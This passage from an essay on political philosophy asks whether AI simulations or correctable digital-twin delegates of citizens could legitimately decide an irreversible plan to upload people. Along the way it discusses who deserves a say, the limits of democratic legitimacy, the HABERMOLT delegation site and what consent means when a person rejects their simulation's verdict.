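For the first plan, either verdict justifies itself. If the organisers count the inhabitants, the plan passes and the inhabitants come to exist, so the organisers were right to count them. If the organisers don't count them, the plan fails and they never exist, so the organisers were right to leave them out. For the second plan, either verdict implies that the other was correct. If the plan passes, the inhabitants exist and should have counted, so it should have failed. If it fails, they never exist and shouldn't have counted, so it should have passed.

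Goodin concludes that the principle has to cover everyone any possible decision might affect. This removes the circularity but would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. An AI planner can propose a vast range of worlds, so the electorate would include the possible inhabitants of all of them, such as the digital servants designed to be content. A planner could then gain votes by describing more of these servants.

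Being affected by a decision may also be a poor reason to get a vote on it. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagines four men proposing to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Similarly, Tomas's sister might be lonely if she uploads and he doesn't. That gives him a reason to consider her feelings, but not obviously to let her vote on whether he keeps his body.

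Some theorists instead give a say to everyone whom a decision would coerce. Compulsory uploading would coerce every living person, including the uncontacted tribe, while voluntary uploading would coerce far fewer people, though it would still affect relatives. Combining the two ideas seems more reasonable than choosing one. The organisers would then weigh the interests of everyone affected, including future inhabitants, and need actual authorisation from the people they intended to coerce.

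### Democratic values and perfect simulations

Even if everyone agreed on who should have a say, simulating those people might not give them one. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, review experiments that use language models to summarise public comments, combine opinions, represent voters and run discussions. They argue against using the models to make formal democratic decisions, and some of their objections apply even to models that predict people's judgments accurately. The table shows how each of the six democratic values they use applies to a perfectly accurate simulation of the public.

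| Value | What it involves | Would a perfect simulation provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone has an equal right to help control political power | It could weigh people equally, but wouldn't give them control |
| Authorisation | People authorise those who act for them and hold them accountable | No |
| Participation | People develop civic virtue by taking part in politics | No |
| Conciliation | Opponents look for compromises, and losers have clear reasons to accept defeat | Only if the losers could check the result |
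| Transformation | People change their views by engaging with one another | No, because only the simulated people would change |
| Collective intelligence | Decisions draw on knowledge and ideas from many people | Yes, in principle |

However accurate a simulation is, it cannot give a person's authorisation, because the person has to do that themselves. For example, a perfect prediction that Tomas will sign a contract does not count as his signature. Real voters could actually consent to the whole procedure beforehand, but the boundary problem, of who should be included, would apply to that vote too.

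Transformation is more unusual because a simulation that works well makes the problem worse. Suppose 30% of living people approve of the plan and 70% of their simulated selves do. The simulated people changed their minds through conversations with one another that the living never had. Cristina Lafont makes a similar criticism of real deliberative panels in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Once panel members have studied a question, their views may no longer match the public's, and she argues that other citizens shouldn't have to defer blindly to conclusions they haven't had a chance to reach themselves. A century of simulated reflection would widen that gap considerably.

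Conciliating the losers depends on whether they can inspect the process. Lazar and Manuali think that procedures for settling conflicts should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that language models are too opaque to qualify. This objection is strong against a model that reads everyone's opinions and writes a joint conclusion, but weaker if each simulated person casts one vote and a simple program counts them, because anyone can check the count. The losers could still dispute whether the votes were really theirs, even if the simulation were right, because no living person can check a simulated century of reflection.

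The collective intelligence of simulated people depends mostly on how accurate the simulations are. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority is more reliable than a single person if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 1,001 people each have a 52% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.05, the earlier formula makes them equivalent to about 20 independent people, and the majority is right only roughly 57% of the time. Accurate simulations would preserve the differences between people that keep their errors from being correlated in this way. They would still lack any knowledge that never reached the engineers, such as a technician's discovery last week that the upload software corrupts old memories. Lazar and Manuali emphasise that political conflict brings such information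 to light.

Lazar and Manuali concede that elected politicians often represent voters badly and that AI agents might follow a voter's wishes more closely, and they think the experiment is worth running. They also say that democratic values matter much more when a state uses force than when people discuss how a chatbot should talk. Jan Leike's simulated panels were meant for chatbot answers, which users can ignore, whereas compulsory uploading would be an extreme use of force.

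### Delegates that people can correct

People who support delegation usually start from the limits of human attention. *Can augmented democracy fulfil the ideal of deliberative democracy* discusses César Hidalgo's proposal to have digital twins make political decisions for people, who don't have time to study every question themselves. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, adds that elections force people to choose between bundles of policies, so someone may vote for a candidate while disliking a third of the programme. A twin could give that person's opinion on each policy separately.

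Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors tested this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers compared random pairs of policies from a list of 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of the answers and had them predict the rest. The models' predictions were more accurate than assuming that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. Adding these predictions to a random sample also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone.

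This supports splitting the upload plan into a hundred separate questions about ownership, privacy and the right to leave, and having twins answer each one. But the Brazilian test, like the earlier tests of twins, measured only present preferences.

HABERMOLT, the website where AI agents deliberate for their users, is a working example of delegation. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of what it learns. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges it has enough in memory to take part in. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed joint statements, and may add one of its own. The site picks the winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs and can choose a winner even when the results form a cycle. The site recalculates the result whenever a user edits an opinion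 or ranking, so no result is final unless the creator closes the deliberation.

Users rarely use this control. By the time Low and colleagues wrote their report, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Of the 91 users who had an opinion from an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions or may never have looked at them. They had some reason to look, because in one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without a new interview began with the same phrase.

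The right to correct an agent offers little protection if people don't use it. In a hypothetical vote, 490 of 1,000 people support the upload plan and 510 oppose it, but the agents of 31 opponents wrongly record them as supporters. The plan passes with 521 votes. If 9% of those 31 people notice and correct the error, about three votes change and the plan still passes. At least 21 of them would have to correct their agents to defeat it.

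Corrections are also hard to interpret. Low and colleagues point out that the site can't distinguish a user who is fixing an agent's mistake from one who has changed their mind. Updating the memory changes what the agent will write, but not the opinions it has already given in other deliberations. This is a nuisance on a website, but in a vote on an irreversible plan, someone might discover the error only after the plan had begun.

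Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement. AI judges rated the site's own method as the best match for users' recorded opinions, but two judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The comparison covered only ten deliberations and relied on AI judges, but its results fit Lazar and Manuali's suspicion that generated statements may win support by being vague. For example, nearly everyone could endorse a statement that technology should respect human dignity, but that statement would not settle whether anyone may stay behind.

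Some work on digital twins explicitly rejects delegation. In *A Replica for our Democracies?*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2025) propose simulating a whole deliberating community to test the rules of deliberation. Organisers could compare ways of recruiting people, or see whether several short sessions work better than one long one. They would first check that the simulation can reproduce a past event. Novelli and colleagues say they don't want to replace real communities with digital copies, because that would oversimplify people. Used this way, simulated citizens would help plan a real panel on uploading but have no say on uploading itself.

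*Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, the shorter version of their argument, also recommends imprecise, hypothetical personas instead of exact copies of individuals, to protect people from surveillance. This conflicts with delegation, because Tomas can correct a delegate only if it is recognisably his, and the detailed records that make it recognisable would also let someone track or manipulate him.

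### Four ways to use the verdict

The organisers could give simulated judgments anything from an advisory role to the final say. The table compares four arrangements.

| Role of the simulation | Whose consent it has | Who is accountable | Power to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to real reviewers | Whoever appointed the reviewers | The reviewers | They can reject the advice |
| Filter before a real vote | Voters consent to the result, but perhaps not to the shortlist | Voters for their choice, organisers for the exclusions | Strong for plans on the ballot, weak for the others |
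| Delegate that each person can correct or withdraw | Each person who appoints one | The person and the delegate's builders | Strong until the decision takes effect |
| Final decision | At most, people who authorised the procedure beforehand | The organisers and builders | None after an irreversible plan begins |

Treating simulated judgments as advice leaves responsibility with people who can explain and defend their decision. But the advice can gain more authority than anyone intended if reviewers find it easier to approve what 70% of the simulated public approved than to explain why they disagreed. To reduce this risk, reviewers could record their own opinion and reasons before they read the simulated arguments, and the organisers could again leave out the percentages.

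A filter can't impose a plan, but it limits what voters can choose. If the planner offers 1,000 worlds and the simulated public passes five, voters never see the other 995, and might have preferred one of them. The organisers should publish the rejected plans, let people petition to restore one, and always keep the present world on the ballot. They could also ask a panel of real people to review 20 rejected plans chosen at random. If 10% of all the rejected plans had been wrongly excluded, a panel that could recognise such mistakes would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one.

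Delegates have the clearest consent, because each user appoints their own. But that consent covers only the user who gave it. If 60% of people appoint delegates and the delegates vote for compulsory uploading, the other 40% haven't consented and would need a vote of their own. If Tomas changes every conclusion of his delegate's that he disagrees with, the delegate ends up giving his present opinion instead of an extrapolated one. He could instead correct only errors about his values and experiences, and accept whatever conclusion followed. That would preserve the extrapolation but weaken his control. If a plan is irreversible, he should at least see his delegate's vote before the count and have time to withdraw it.

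One serious defence of treating the simulation's judgment as final is that democracies already let courts and central banks make decisions that voters can't overturn the next day. A public could authorise a simulated assembly in the same way, perhaps because it expects the assembly to be less selfish than voters are. But judges publish reasons that other people can criticise, and later governments can change the law or a bank's powers. A decision to upload everyone would remove any chance of such criticism and correction, and its opponents would lose their bodies under a procedure that other people had approved.

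### When a person rejects their simulation's verdict

Suppose that Tomas's simulated self approves of compulsory uploading. Tomas reads the reasons, thinks about them for a month, and still refuses. His refusal is some evidence that the simulation is wrong. Say the engineers were 80% confident that he would approve after full reflection. If they are right, he might still have a 50% chance of refusing after a month, because he hasn't finished reflecting. If they are wrong, the chance might be 90%. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should fall to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.18), or about 69%. They can still reasonably believe that he would eventually approve.

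That belief doesn't turn his refusal into consent. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin accepted that forcing someone to do something for his own good may sometimes be justified, but he warned against claiming that the person isn't being forced if his "real" self wants it. Rulers who believe this can ignore what people actually say. A simulation would make the claim more tempting by producing a transcript of what the "real" self supposedly says. If the organisers upload Tomas anyway, they should at least admit that they are coercing him.

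They also owe him reasons he can examine and a chance to reply. He might notice that his simulation changed its mind after assuming his farm would fail, which he knows is false. The engineers should then correct the assumption and run the simulation again, under the same rules for reruns as before. If he finds no factual mistake, he could go through the extrapolation and identify the first step he rejects. That would show whether he disputes the evidence, the weight his simulation gave it, or the kind of person his simulation became.

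The organisers should exempt Tomas where they can. Competent patients can generally refuse an operation even if their doctors are sure they will be grateful later, and uploading is at least as personal. The voluntary version of the plan allows this exemption. The organisers couldn't exempt him from a change to the planet's climate, so he might have to accept a result he opposes, as people do when they lose an election. The plan would then have to be justified by a fair vote and by what it prevents, such as a famine, rather than by his simulated approval. The organisers might also owe him compensation if the plan ruined his farm.

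The case is harder if Tomas had signed an agreement to accept whatever his simulation decided. He would have given actual consent, and people sometimes bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. But Ulysses knew what he would want to do and why he should be stopped, while Tomas would have agreed to a decision that nobody could describe to him beforehand. If the decision is reversible, such as how to invest his savings, it may be reasonable to hold him to the agreement. If he would lose his body, he should be able to withdraw until the procedure begins, as a patient can after signing a consent form.

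A simulation may also object to something the person wants. Tomas's sister wants to upload, but her simulated self concludes that she would regret it. The organisers should tell her this, explain the reasons and perhaps ask her to wait a few months, especially if the procedure is irreversible. If she still wants to upload, her simulation shouldn't be able to stop her, just as Tomas's shouldn't be able to make him join her.
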